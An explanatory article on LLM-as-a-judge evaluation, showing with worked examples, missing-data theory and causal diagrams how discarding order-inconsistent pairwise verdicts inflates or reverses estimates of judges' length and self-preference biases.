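# How filtering out inconsistent judgments distorts estimates of evaluator bias

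## Judging in both orders, and what is done with verdicts that disagree

Developers of language models often use one language model to grade the output of others. In pairwise grading, the grading model, or judge, reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Researchers then count wins, either to rank the models that wrote the answers or to study the judge itself. A judge often changes its verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, so many evaluation pipelines run each comparison in both orders and discard those on which the verdicts disagree. Any later measurement, such as of the judge's preference for long answers, uses only the remaining comparisons, and this filtering can change the result considerably.

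Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 judged the first answer more detailed, and when the researchers swapped the two, it judged the other answer, now first, more detailed. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes position bias as by far the most-discussed form of judge inconsistency and links inconsistency to how close the two answers are.

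Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Length also matters in less contrived material. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longer of two news summaries won about 74% of decided pairs, and about 57% when all summaries had the same length budget.

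Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own text. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) compared the scores judges gave their own responses with those they gave other models' responses, and found that they tended to rate their own more favorably.

Length bias and self-preference are feature biases, meaning they depend on a property of the answer other than its quality. Swapping two answers does not change which is longer, so showing both orders balances out the effect of position but leaves a feature bias in place. Swapping is therefore a natural first step in measuring a feature bias.

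### The four outcomes of a swap pair

A swap pair is the two verdicts that a judge gives on the same two answers, once in each display order. Under forced choice the judge must name a winner each time. Models mostly comply: in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where the prompt offered no tie, the judges returned one in only 7 of 75,766 verdicts. Two possible verdicts in each of two orders make four outcomes. Take 1,000 swap pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and these invented counts:

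| Outcome | Verdict with the longer answer first | Verdict with the shorter answer first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer picked twice | Longer | Longer | 309 |
| Shorter answer picked twice | Shorter | Shorter | 113 |
| First slot picked twice | Longer | Shorter | 509 |
| Second slot picked twice | Shorter | Longer | 69 |

The judge picks the same answer both times in 309 + 113 = 422 pairs, which are the consistent pairs. In the other 578, the inconsistent pairs, it picks the same slot both times and therefore a different answer each time. The retention rate R, the share of swap pairs that a consistency filter would keep, is 42.2%. The judge favours the first slot, picking it in 1,440 of the 2,000 verdicts (72%).

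A high win rate for longer answers is evidence of length bias only if the longer answers are no better than the shorter ones. We assume here that they are equally good, so an unbiased judge would pick the longer answer half the time. The estimate of length bias is then the difference between the win rate and 50%, which depends on how the analyst handles the 578 inconsistent pairs.

### Five ways to handle a disagreement

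| Rule | What happens to the 578 inconsistent pairs | Result for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | They leave the data | 309 of 422, or 73.2% |
| Recode as ties | Each counts as half a win for either answer | 598 of 1,000, or 59.8% |
| Average both orders | Each adds one verdict for the longer answer and one for the shorter | 1,196 of 2,000, or 59.8% |
| Count as errors | Each stays in the total and earns no win | 309 of 1,000, or 30.9% |
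| Remap | New labels replace the original verdicts before a statistical model reads them | Depends on the labels and the model |

The usual starting point is the 2023 protocol of Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chat models, and had both language models and 58 expert-level human labelers compare the answers. They proposed two remedies for position bias. The conservative one, which they used in their experiments, is to call the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and declare a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. Inconsistent results count as ties. The more aggressive one is to assign positions at random, which they expected to work at large scale.

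That paper reports GPT-4's agreement with human experts in two ways. The first count includes ties and treats inconsistent verdicts as ties, while the second includes only non-tie votes. On first-turn answers, agreement was 66% over 1,343 votes by the first count and 85% over 859 votes by the second. Not all of this rise comes from dropping inconsistent verdicts, because the second count also drops genuine ties, and two random judges would agree 50% of the time under it, compared with 33% under the first.

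Dropping inconsistent verdicts is called consistency filtering, and the share of wins among the remaining verdicts is the filtered win rate. Zheng and colleagues excluded ties when they looked for self-preference. They reported that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. If they also counted inconsistent verdicts as ties here, as the setup implies, these win rates left out the inconsistent pairs. They thought the data too limited to establish self-preference.

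Zarei and colleagues (2026) report a result with both denominators. They checked whether judges rank summaries in circles, preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. They looked only at triples in which the verdicts on all three pairs were consistent, which left between 117 and 365 of 800 triples, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. For GPT-OSS-120b, with the article placed before the summaries, circles made up 1.70% of the remaining triples and 0.75% of all 800. They present the 0.75% figure as a conservative lower bound, since a judge too biased to rank anything should not be credited with avoiding circles.

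**Recoding as ties.** *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model for ranking with several judges, scores a tie as one half, as does the 59.8% in the table. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) describes a protocol that runs every pair in both orders, records a win only when the two verdicts match, and counts inconsistent pairs as ties. But it defines the win rate as the fraction of queries on which the judge prefers a given configuration, so a tie adds nothing to either side's rate. The paper doesn't report the pairwise results. With the counts above, the win rate under this definition would be 30.9% for the longer answer and 11.3% for the shorter one. A reader who compared 30.9% with 50% would wrongly conclude that the judge dislikes long answers.

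It is also debatable whether an inconsistent pair resembles a tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that rate the relevance of search results, treats contradictory verdicts as ties. In around 75% of these tied pairs, the judge's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. Giving opposite verdicts with high confidence is different from judging the two answers equal.

**Averaging** counts the verdicts from both orders equally and gives the swap-averaged win rate. Under forced choice, this equals the win rate from recoding inconsistent pairs as ties worth half a win to each answer, because each answer in an inconsistent pair wins once. Lee and colleagues measured length bias this way on 200 samples. They wrote a padded version of each response, showed the judge each pair in both orders, and calculated how often it preferred the concise original. The equivalent figure in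 the running example is 40.2%. Some pipelines average probabilities instead of verdicts. Liu and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues (2026), who average the judge's probability of choosing the same candidate across the two orders before fitting a ranking model.

Placing the answers in random order is similar to averaging but takes fewer judge calls. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) randomizes the position of the correct answer in three new bias benchmarks. With one call per pair, the expected win rate for the longer answer would again be 59.8%, but the results would not show which pairs are inconsistent.

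**Counting inconsistent verdicts as errors** suits tests with a known right answer, where the judge earns credit only for picking that answer in both orders. The nearest example is again *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, which reports each judge's accuracy with and without ties. From this comparison, the paper concludes that judges are accurate when they express a decisive preference, and that much of their trouble is with equivocal cases. The rule works badly as a measure of length bias because the two answers' shares no longer add up to 100%, the same problem as with Levy and colleagues' win rate.

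**Remapping.** *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another's values and collects each comparison in both orders. If a judge's preferred response changes when the order is reversed, *EigenBench* replaces both verdicts with ties. In the running example, this would turn 1,156 of the 2,000 verdicts into ties. *EigenBench* then fits a model to the altered verdicts to estimate, among other things, how readily each judge declares a tie. Reversals caused by position therefore raise that estimate, even if the judge never declared a tie.

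### What an "Equal" option adds

Many prompts, including the default MT-Bench prompt, let the judge call the two answers equal. Three possible verdicts in each of two orders give nine combinations, which Zarei and colleagues sort into four kinds: the judge picks the same answer twice, picks the same position twice (a "strict reversal"), says "Equal" twice, or says "Equal" in only one order. The last kind cannot occur under forced choice, and pipelines differ in how they handle it. Chang and colleagues leave both verdicts as they are. Under the MT-Bench rule, neither answer wins, because neither was preferred in both orders. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, count the pair of verdicts as inconsistent.

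One might expect the option to drain off the doubtful cases and leave the rest consistent. Zarei and colleagues put 1,200 swap pairs to each of four judges under two prompt layouts, and found that offering "Equal" on its own raised total disagreement in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the results were:

| Outcome | Forced choice | With "Equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary picked twice | 72.9% | 48.2% |
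| Same slot picked twice | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| "Equal" in one order only | – | 26.4% |
| "Equal" in both orders | – | 12.6% |

Strict reversals fell by half when judges could answer "Equal", but a filter that requires the same winner in both orders would keep far fewer pairs than it would without that option. Adding the option can also change the disagreement rate of a judge that almost never uses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" in 1 of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

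Adding a written analysis of each summary before the verdict reduced disagreement. Combined with the "Equal" option and separate verdicts on four criteria, it cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%. But most of the verdicts that agreed were "Equal" in both orders, and the same summary won both times in only 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs. So even when the inconsistency rate is low, few verdicts may remain for estimating a feature bias.

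### How much data is at stake

Published inconsistency rates suggest that a retention rate of 42.2% is not extreme. Feng and colleagues, who developed the SAGE test suite for judges, sampled 1,120 answer pairs and measured how often the verdict in one order failed to mirror the verdict in the other. The inconsistency rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These figures include one-sided ties as well as slot-picking. A filter that keeps only pairs with the same winner in both orders would retain at most 23.8%, 55.6% and 74.7% of the pairs, respectively.

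Those are small models, but larger ones of the same period had the problem too. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro failed to keep their preferences in nearly a quarter of SAGE's difficult cases, in which all the answers to a question came from a single model. Under forced choice, Zarei and colleagues saw reversals on 24% to 53% of pairs. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the tie rate ranged from about 24% to over 45%. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first slot in more than 99% of judgments on matched swaps. Each consistent pair includes one vote for the second slot, so fewer than 2% of that judge's pairs can be consistent, and a filter would leave almost nothing to study.

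These rates vary with the judge, the prompt and how close the answers are, and newer models may do better. Still, filters commonly remove a quarter of the data, and removing half is not unusual.

In the running example, the filter removes 57.8% of the pairs and raises the win rate for longer answers from 59.8% to 73.2%. Measured as excess over 50%, the apparent length bias rises from 9.8 points to 23.2, because the discarded pairs split evenly between longer and shorter answers. A defender of the filter can argue that those pairs reflect only position, so removing them reveals the judge's preference on length. A critic can argue that the surviving pairs are a selected group, perhaps those on which length was strong enough to overcome position. Which of the two numbers, if either, is closer to the bias the judge would show if display order had no effect?

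## What missing-data theory and causal diagrams say about dropping items

Whether 59.8% or 73.2% is the better figure depends on what the analyst wants to know. A win rate can describe how the judge behaves or its latent preference, meaning the verdict it would give if display order had no effect. An analyst may instead want only a set of verdicts that are mostly right. Filtering affects each of these targets differently.

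### Behavior, latent preference and accuracy

Suppose a developer plans to use the judge as it is, with one call per comparison and the answers in random order. In the running example, the longer answer will win 59.8% of the time. No data are missing for estimating this rate, because the judge gave a verdict in all 2,000 calls, and the 1,156 verdicts in inconsistent pairs are as much a part of its behavior as the other 844. The filtered rate of 73.2% describes a different system, one that discards inconsistent pairs before counting wins.

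When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, it is reasonable to take that answer as its latent preference. When it picks the same slot twice, the verdicts show which slot it favored but not which answer it would otherwise have chosen. The latent preference is therefore missing for 578 of the 1,000 pairs, and any overall figure depends on an assumption about them:

| Assumption about the 578 inconsistent pairs | Pairs with a latent preference for the longer answer |
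|---|---|
| All favor the shorter answer | 309 of 1,000 (30.9%) |
| They split evenly | 598 of 1,000 (59.8%) |
| They split as the consistent pairs do, 423 to 155 | 732 of 1,000 (73.2%) |
| All favor the longer answer | 887 of 1,000 (88.7%) |

Estimating latent preference with the filtered win rate requires assuming that the dropped pairs resemble the retained ones, while using the swap-averaged win rate requires assuming that the dropped pairs split evenly. The verdicts alone are not enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

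The case for filtering is strongest when the goal is accuracy. If one of the two answers really is better, an inconsistent pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge's accuracy on such pairs is 50%. Dropping them raises the accuracy of the remaining verdicts whenever the judge is right on more than half of the consistent pairs. Someone who wants clean labels for training another model therefore has good reason to filter.

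### Filtering with a guarantee

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a filter of this kind that comes with a bound on the error rate. Their method shows the judge each pair in both orders and reads off the probability that the judge assigns to one particular answer each time. It averages the two probabilities to get *p* and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*s* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

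The score *s* is 0 when the judge is certain and about 0.69 when *p* is 50%. The method accepts a verdict if *s* is at or below a threshold and otherwise abstains.

The method sets the threshold using a calibration set of pairs that people have already judged. The user chooses a tolerable error rate α, say 10%. Each accepted verdict that matches the human label subtracts α from a running sum, each accepted error adds 1 − α, and each rejected pair adds nothing. With α at 10%, nine correct verdicts offset one error. The method picks the highest threshold at which the sum is −1 or lower, which leaves a margin for one new, unlabeled pair. The error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most α on average, but only if the new pairs are exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning roughly that both come from the same source and in no special order.

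This is related to a consistency filter but not identical to one. In an inconsistent pair, the judge gives a particular answer more than 50% in one order and less than 50% in the other, so the average lies between 25% and 75% and *s* is at least 0.56. Any threshold below 0.56 therefore rejects every inconsistent pair. It also rejects consistent pairs in which the judge has only a weak preference, such as 55% for the same answer in both orders. Badshah and colleagues also tested plain agreement between the two orders as a measure of confidence. For every judge and benchmark in their main comparison, agreement separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well than their score did.

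The effect on accuracy can be large. On human-labeled comparisons from MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct erred on 26.2% of pairs when the researchers averaged both orders. With α at 10%, the method accepted 24.6% of pairs, and the error rate among them was 9.7%. These figures imply an error rate of about 32% among the rejected pairs, so the judge was right on roughly two thirds of them.

The guarantee does not cover the rejected pairs. A rejected pair adds nothing to the sum, so the threshold would be the same even if the judge had been wrong on all of them. The guarantee also does not limit whether errors in the accepted pairs favor longer or shorter answers. If the longer answer is better in half of the accepted pairs, a 9.7% error rate is compatible with a win rate for longer answers anywhere from 40.3%, if all the errors favor shorter answers, to 59.7%, if they all favor longer ones.

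A plain consistency filter uses no human labels and has no such guarantee. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is the worse one. The verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers cancelled position bias by scoring both orders. On pairs like these, a consistency filter may lower accuracy, because the judge can be consistently wrong on the pairs the filter keeps.

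### Three ways for data to go missing

For latent preference, the important question is why the values are missing. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. In Rubin's theory, every data point has some probability of being missing, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three classes of missing data that follow from this.

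Data are missing completely at random if every case is equally likely to be missing. This happens when a weighing scale runs out of batteries, for example, or when a judging call fails because the user has exceeded a rate limit. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats empty responses from slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as missing completely at random. Losing verdicts completely at random makes a win rate less precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

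Data are missing at random, but not necessarily completely at random, if the probability that a value is missing is the same within groups that the analyst can define from recorded data. For instance, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but if someone has recorded the surface, the analyst can compare measurements taken on the same kind of surface. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of judges for a dental hygiene coach, Gemma-4-31B-it had the most missing scores, 1.6%. If only the judge's identity affected whether a score was missing, those scores would be missing at random, and analyzing each judge separately would be sound.

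Data are missing not at random if neither condition holds. Missingness then depends on the value itself, even among cases that are alike on everything recorded (*Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies*). Refused verdicts are a likely example. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt, found that one judge declined a quarter of the relevance items while another declined none of the same prompts. It concludes that the missing verdicts are not missing at random and reports worst-case bounds next to the estimate from answered items. This conclusion conflicts with counting safety refusals as missing completely at random, but it is more convincing, since a judge that refuses is usually reacting to the content, which would also have shaped its verdict.

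### Why a consistency filter usually belongs in the last class

A consistency filter drops items based on the judge's verdicts, whereas a rate limit drops them for reasons unrelated to what the judge thinks of the answers. In a simple model of the filter, each pair has a number for how strongly the judge leans toward the longer answer, with negative numbers for a lean toward the shorter one. The sign of this number is the latent preference. The first slot adds 3 points to whichever answer occupies it. The judge then picks the same answer in both orders only if the lean is greater than 3 in either direction. Otherwise, it picks whichever answer is in the first slot.

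In a hypothetical set of ten pairs, the leans are −6, −4, −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, so length has no effect overall. A length bias then adds 1.5 to every lean.

| | No length bias | Length adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent preference for the longer answer | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Of those pairs, retained | 2 of 5 | 3 of 7 |
| Of pairs with a latent preference for the shorter answer, retained | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
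| Filtered win rate | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Swap-averaged win rate | 50% | 60% |

The filter is harmless here only when there is no length bias, because it then removes preferences in both directions at the same rate and the win rate stays at 50%. If there is a length bias, preferences for the longer answer are stronger on average and more likely to survive the filter. The length bias therefore makes the data missing not at random, because whether a preference is missing depends on which answer it favors.

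In the biased column, the swap-averaged rate is below the true figure of 70% and the filtered rate is above it. The sizes of these gaps depend on how the leans are distributed and how strong the position effect is, so we can't infer much about their usual size from these ten pairs.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* links inconsistency to how close the two answers are, as one would expect if position decides the judgment when the judge's lean is weak. Inconsistency could instead be unrelated to the judge's lean. If a software fault cut off the second answer in a random 40% of pairs, in both orders, and the judge then always picked the first, those pairs would be missing completely at random, and the filtered win rate would be a good estimate of latent preference.

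The analyst might still be able to correct the estimate if filtering depended only on how close each pair was, and closeness had been recorded. Suppose half of the pairs are close and half are clear-cut. The judge has a latent preference for the longer answer in 70% of the close pairs and 50% of the clear-cut ones, or 60% overall. If the filter keeps 30% of the close pairs and 90% of the clear-cut ones, regardless of which answer the judge prefers, the longer answer's win rate falls to 55%, which is half the original excess over 50%. The preferences are missing at random given closeness, so the analyst can recover the 60% figure by weighting each retained close pair by 1/0.3 and each retained clear-cut pair by 1/0.9.

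In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) describe this method, inverse probability weighting, for medical studies that lose patients. They warn that it works only if the analyst has recorded every additional factor that independently predicts both selection and the outcome, and that nobody can be sure they have. The method also requires every group to have a nonzero chance of being kept. If a judge always picks the first slot on close pairs, the filter drops all of those pairs and leaves none to weight.

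Some analysts fit a regression of the verdict on the length difference instead of computing a win rate. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that dropping incomplete cases from such a regression leaves the estimated effect unbiased if missingness depends only on the explanatory variable, here the length difference. If missingness also depends on the outcome, here the verdict, the estimate is generally biased, in both linear and logistic regression. Whether a judgment is consistent normally depends on both, because length contributes to the lean and the lean determines the verdict.

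### Length, quality and consistency in a causal diagram

Missing-data theory describes when filtering distorts an estimate. A causal diagram, which draws each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow, helps show where the distortion comes from. Hernán and colleagues list three reasons two variables can be associated. One may cause the other, they may share a cause, or the analyst may have restricted the data based on something they both affect. Hernán and colleagues use the term "selection bias" only for the third.

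In their example, a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers, because something else must have caused their disease. Elwert and Winship (2014) call a variable with two such causes a collider. They point out that selecting on the outcome, or on something that happens after it, can cause bias. Consistency comes after the outcome, since it exists only once the judge has given both verdicts.

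In the diagram for a judge, the length difference and the quality difference each have an arrow to the judge's lean. The lean and the position effect each have an arrow to consistency. Length and quality therefore both affect consistency through the lean. When the longer answer is also the better one, they act in the same direction, and the lean easily exceeds the position effect. If the shorter answer is better, length and quality act in opposite directions, so position more often determines the verdict.

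In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of answers, A and B, length and quality are unrelated, and each combination in the table below starts with 250 pairs. The filter keeps 90% of the pairs in which length and quality favor the same answer and 40% of those in which they conflict.

| Pairs retained | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 225 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
| B is longer | 100 of 250 | 225 of 250 |

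The longer answer is better in 500 of the original 1,000 pairs (50%) and in 450 of the 650 retained pairs (69%). The filter has created an association between length and quality that was not in the original data.

The effect on a bias estimate depends on the analysis. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in every retained pair. The filtered win rate for longer answers is then 69.2%, and an analyst who relies on length and quality being unrelated in the original data will report an excess of 19.2 points over 50%. The excess is only 12.5 points across all verdicts, because those on the 350 inconsistent pairs split evenly between longer and shorter answers.

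An analyst who checks the 650 retained verdicts against human labels finds that all are correct and sees no sign of length bias. Across all verdicts, however, the judge is right 95% of the time when the longer answer is better and 70% of the time when the shorter one is. The filter hid this gap by discarding 60% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Classifiers that abstain when unsure can cause a similar problem for groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention generally raises average accuracy but can widen the differences between groups, and that it can seem to work well if nobody checks each group separately. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining is not a neutral remedy. Neither paper is about language models as judges, but pairs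 in which the shorter answer is better could be affected in the same way as these groups, so their retention rate is worth reporting separately.

The overall retention rate is a poor guide to how much filtering distorts the estimate. When length and quality agree in half of all pairs, the longer answer is better in *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the retained pairs, where *a* is the retention rate when they agree and *c* the rate when they conflict. Rates of 90% and 40% give 69%, and so do rates of 45% and 20%, although the filter then keeps half as many pairs. If both rates were 20%, the share would remain at 50%.

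A closer parallel comes from research on policing. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) discuss estimates of racial discrimination that rely on records of stops and arrests. Those records cover only people officers chose to detain, so the officers under study also determined who entered the data. In much the same way, a judge's own verdicts determine which pairs remain after filtering.

### When the path is absent

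If length affects neither the verdicts nor consistency, the diagram has no arrow from length to the lean. The filter then retains items at the same rate whether length and quality agree or conflict, so the association in the table does not arise. The filter still discards data, but it does not create the appearance of length bias through this mechanism. The same holds for self-preference if authorship does not influence the judge.

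Filtering can still bias the estimate even when length has no effect on consistency. *Invited Commentary* (2017), an article on selection bias without colliders, explains that restricting the data by a factor unrelated to the exposure can also cause bias if the exposure affects the outcome. In the example of close and clear-cut pairs, length did not affect which pairs survived, but the filter cut the apparent preference for longer answers from 60% to 55% because it removed most of the pairs on which length mattered.

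*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) connects such diagrams with Rubin's classes. It proves that, under two technical conditions, data are missing at random if and only if the diagram contains no paths of certain kinds. It also warns against adding variables indiscriminately, because variables that affect only missingness may worsen the bias when the target cannot be recovered from the data. A prompt template that changes only the position effect might be such a variable.

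According to the paper, investigators should argue from their knowledge of the subject that no harmful path exists, rather than assume it. In a study of length bias that uses a consistency filter, they would usually have to argue that length does not affect the judge's lean, which is the question the study is meant to answer.

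## How much the filter changes a bias estimate

When the judge must pick a winner in every comparison, the counts alone determine the gap between the filtered and swap-averaged win rates, for any judge and feature. Any estimate of latent preference also requires an assumption about the dropped pairs.

### The retention rate sets the gap

Let *L* be the number of swap pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer twice, *S* the number in which it picks the shorter answer twice, and *I* the number of inconsistent pairs. The total is *N* = *L* + *S* + *I*, and the retention rate is *R* = (*L* + *S*)/*N*.

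The filtered win rate for the longer answer is *L*/(*L* + *S*). Subtracting one half gives the filtered excess:

*L*/(*L* + *S*) − 1/2 = (*L* − *S*) / [2(*L* + *S*)]

The swap-averaged win rate uses all 2*N* verdicts. The longer answer wins two of them in each of the *L* pairs and one in each of the *I* pairs, which makes 2*L* + *I* wins. Because 2*L* + *I* − *N* equals *L* − *S*, the swap-averaged excess is:

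(2*L* + *I*)/(2*N*) − 1/2 = (*L* − *S*) / (2*N*)

Both fractions have *L* − *S* on top. Dividing the first by the second leaves *N*/(*L* + *S*), which is 1/*R*, so:

**filtered excess = swap-averaged excess / *R***

In the running example, *L* − *S* is 309 − 113 = 196. The swap-averaged excess is 196/2,000, or 9.8 points, and the filtered excess is 196/844, or 23.2 points. Dividing 9.8 by 0.422 also gives 23.2.

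Since *R* is never above 1, filtering can only enlarge the excess or leave it unchanged. It can't turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. If the swap-averaged excess is zero, the filtered excess is zero too. A retention rate of 75% enlarges the excess by a third, and one of 50% doubles it.

In the earlier example of close and clear-cut pairs, the filter also moved the estimate away from 50%, as it always does. It raised the estimated preference for longer answers from 53%, the swap-averaged win rate, to 55%, which was still below the latent preference of 60%. The filter kept 60% of the pairs, so the swap-averaged win rate's 3-point excess over 50% is divided by 0.6 to give the filtered excess of 5 points.

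The retention rate also limits the swap-averaged excess, which can be at most half of *R* because *L* − *S* is at most *L* + *S*. At a retention rate of 42.2%, the swap-averaged win rate must lie between 28.9% and 71.1%, even if every consistent pair goes to the same kind of answer. For the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, fewer than 2% of pairs can be consistent, so its swap-averaged win rate for longer answers must be within one point of 50%, while its filtered win rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

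Filtering increases the excess without strengthening the evidence that a bias exists. To test whether a judge has any length bias, an analyst would ask how often a fair coin would split the 422 consistent pairs as unevenly as 309 to 113. The inconsistent pairs favor neither side, so the test gives the same answer with or without them. Filtering multiplies the excess by 1/*R*, and it multiplies the standard error, calculated assuming no bias, by the same factor. A result of 73.2% after filtering is therefore no stronger evidence that the judge is biased than the unfiltered 59.8%.

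Filtering also removes all sign of position bias from the data, however strong the bias was. Each consistent pair has one vote for each slot, so the first slot gets exactly 50% of the retained verdicts. In the running example, its share falls from 1,440 of 2,000 verdicts to 422 of 844. Finding no position bias in the filtered verdicts therefore does not show that the filter has removed the bias's influence on the other estimates.

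### When the judge may answer "Equal"

The identity depends on each dropped pair splitting evenly between the two answers, but a pair can split unevenly if the judge is allowed to answer "Equal". Suppose "Equal" counts as half a win for each answer. If the judge picks the longer answer in one order and says "Equal" in the other, the longer answer gets 1.5 wins out of 2. A filter that requires the same winner in both orders drops this pair, even though the two verdicts together favor the longer answer.

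Let *U*<sub>L</sub> be the number of pairs with one "Equal" and one vote for the longer answer, and *U*<sub>S</sub> the number with one "Equal" and one vote for the shorter. The swap-averaged excess becomes:

(*L* − *S*)/(2*N*) + (*U*<sub>L</sub> − *U*<sub>S</sub>)/(4*N*)

The filtered excess depends only on *L* and *S*. The identity still holds if the one-sided ties cancel out, with *R* now the share of pairs in which the same answer wins twice. If they do not cancel out, filtering can even reverse the direction of the estimated bias. For example, a judge that compares 1,000 pairs in both orders might pick the longer answer twice in 200 pairs and the shorter answer twice in 220. In another 200 pairs, it votes once for the longer answer and once for "Equal", and in 100 it votes once for the shorter answer and once for "Equal". In the other 280, it picks the same slot twice. The longer answer's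 swap-averaged win rate is 51.5%, but its filtered win rate is 200 of 420, or 47.6%.

One-sided ties made up 26.4% of GPT-5-mini's pairs in the earlier table from Zarei and colleagues. If all of them favored the longer summary, they would add 6.6 points to the swap-averaged excess, and dividing that excess by the retention rate of 0.482 would overestimate the filtered excess by 13.7 points. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the summaries first, the same division would give the filtered excess exactly, because the model never answered "Equal".

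### Comparisons between groups

The filter inflates a single estimate without changing its sign, but it can reverse a comparison between groups because it divides each group's excess by that group's own retention rate. The table shows 1,000 invented swap pairs for each of three conditions.

| | Longer twice | Shorter twice | Inconsistent | *R* | Swap-averaged | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
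| History questions, old prompt | 300 | 100 | 600 | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Coding questions, old prompt | 550 | 350 | 100 | 90% | 60% | 61.1% |
| History questions, new prompt | 650 | 250 | 100 | 90% | 70% | 72.2% |

With the old prompt, longer answers win 60% of verdicts on both history and coding. After filtering, they win 75% on history and 61.1% on coding, so the judge's length bias looks much worse on history. The new prompt raises the win rate for longer answers on history from 60% to 70%, but the filtered rate falls from 75% to 72.2%. A developer who looked only at the filtered figures would think the new prompt had slightly reduced length bias.

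The reversal happens because the excess only doubled, from 10 points to 20, while the retention rate grew by a factor of 2.25, from 40% to 90%. If the retention rate had risen only to 80%, the filtered rate would have been 75% with both prompts.

The filtered comparison could still be right about latent preference if the 600 inconsistent history pairs split three to one like the consistent ones, but it misrepresents the judge's behavior whether or not they do.

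Retention rates differ between the groups that researchers compare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often judges changed their verdict after the two answers were swapped on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and the harder JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench for GPT-4o-mini, and from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The median across 16 judges rose from about 9% to about 17%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. If we treat every change as a change of winner, a swap-averaged excess of 5 points for GPT-4o-mini would become 5.7 points on MT-Bench and 8.1 points on JudgeBench after filtering.

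Differences between judges can be even larger. If the filter kept as many pairs as the inconsistency rates of Feng and colleagues' three SAGE judges allow, it would enlarge the same excess about three times as much for the least consistent judge as for the most consistent one.

The prompt's layout also affects how much filtering changes the estimate. Under forced choice, DeepSeek-V3.1 was consistent on 561 of 1,200 pairs when Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, and on 808 when they put it after. If the swap-averaged excess were the same in both layouts, the filtered estimate would be 44% larger with the article first. For GPT-OSS-120b the counts were 898 and 916, so filtering would barely change a comparison of the two layouts.

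An intervention meant to make a judge more careful is especially likely to change retention. In one forced-choice setting, GPT-4o-mini compared summaries on separate criteria and was inconsistent on 82.2% of pairs, but on only 63.2% when it first wrote an analysis of each summary. Retention therefore rose from 17.8% to 36.8%, which would cut a filtered excess by more than half even if the analysis had no effect on how often longer summaries won. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article first, writing the analyses first raised inconsistency from 32.8% to 40.9%, so the filter would make an unchanged excess look larger.

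Accuracy estimates show a related effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how lowering a model's sampling temperature, which makes its output less random, affects its accuracy as a judge. They collected verdicts in groups of four, balanced across the two display orders. Qwen3.6-27B produced more two-to-two ties at the lower temperature. Deciding ties by coin toss instead of counting them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points, even though the votes were the same.

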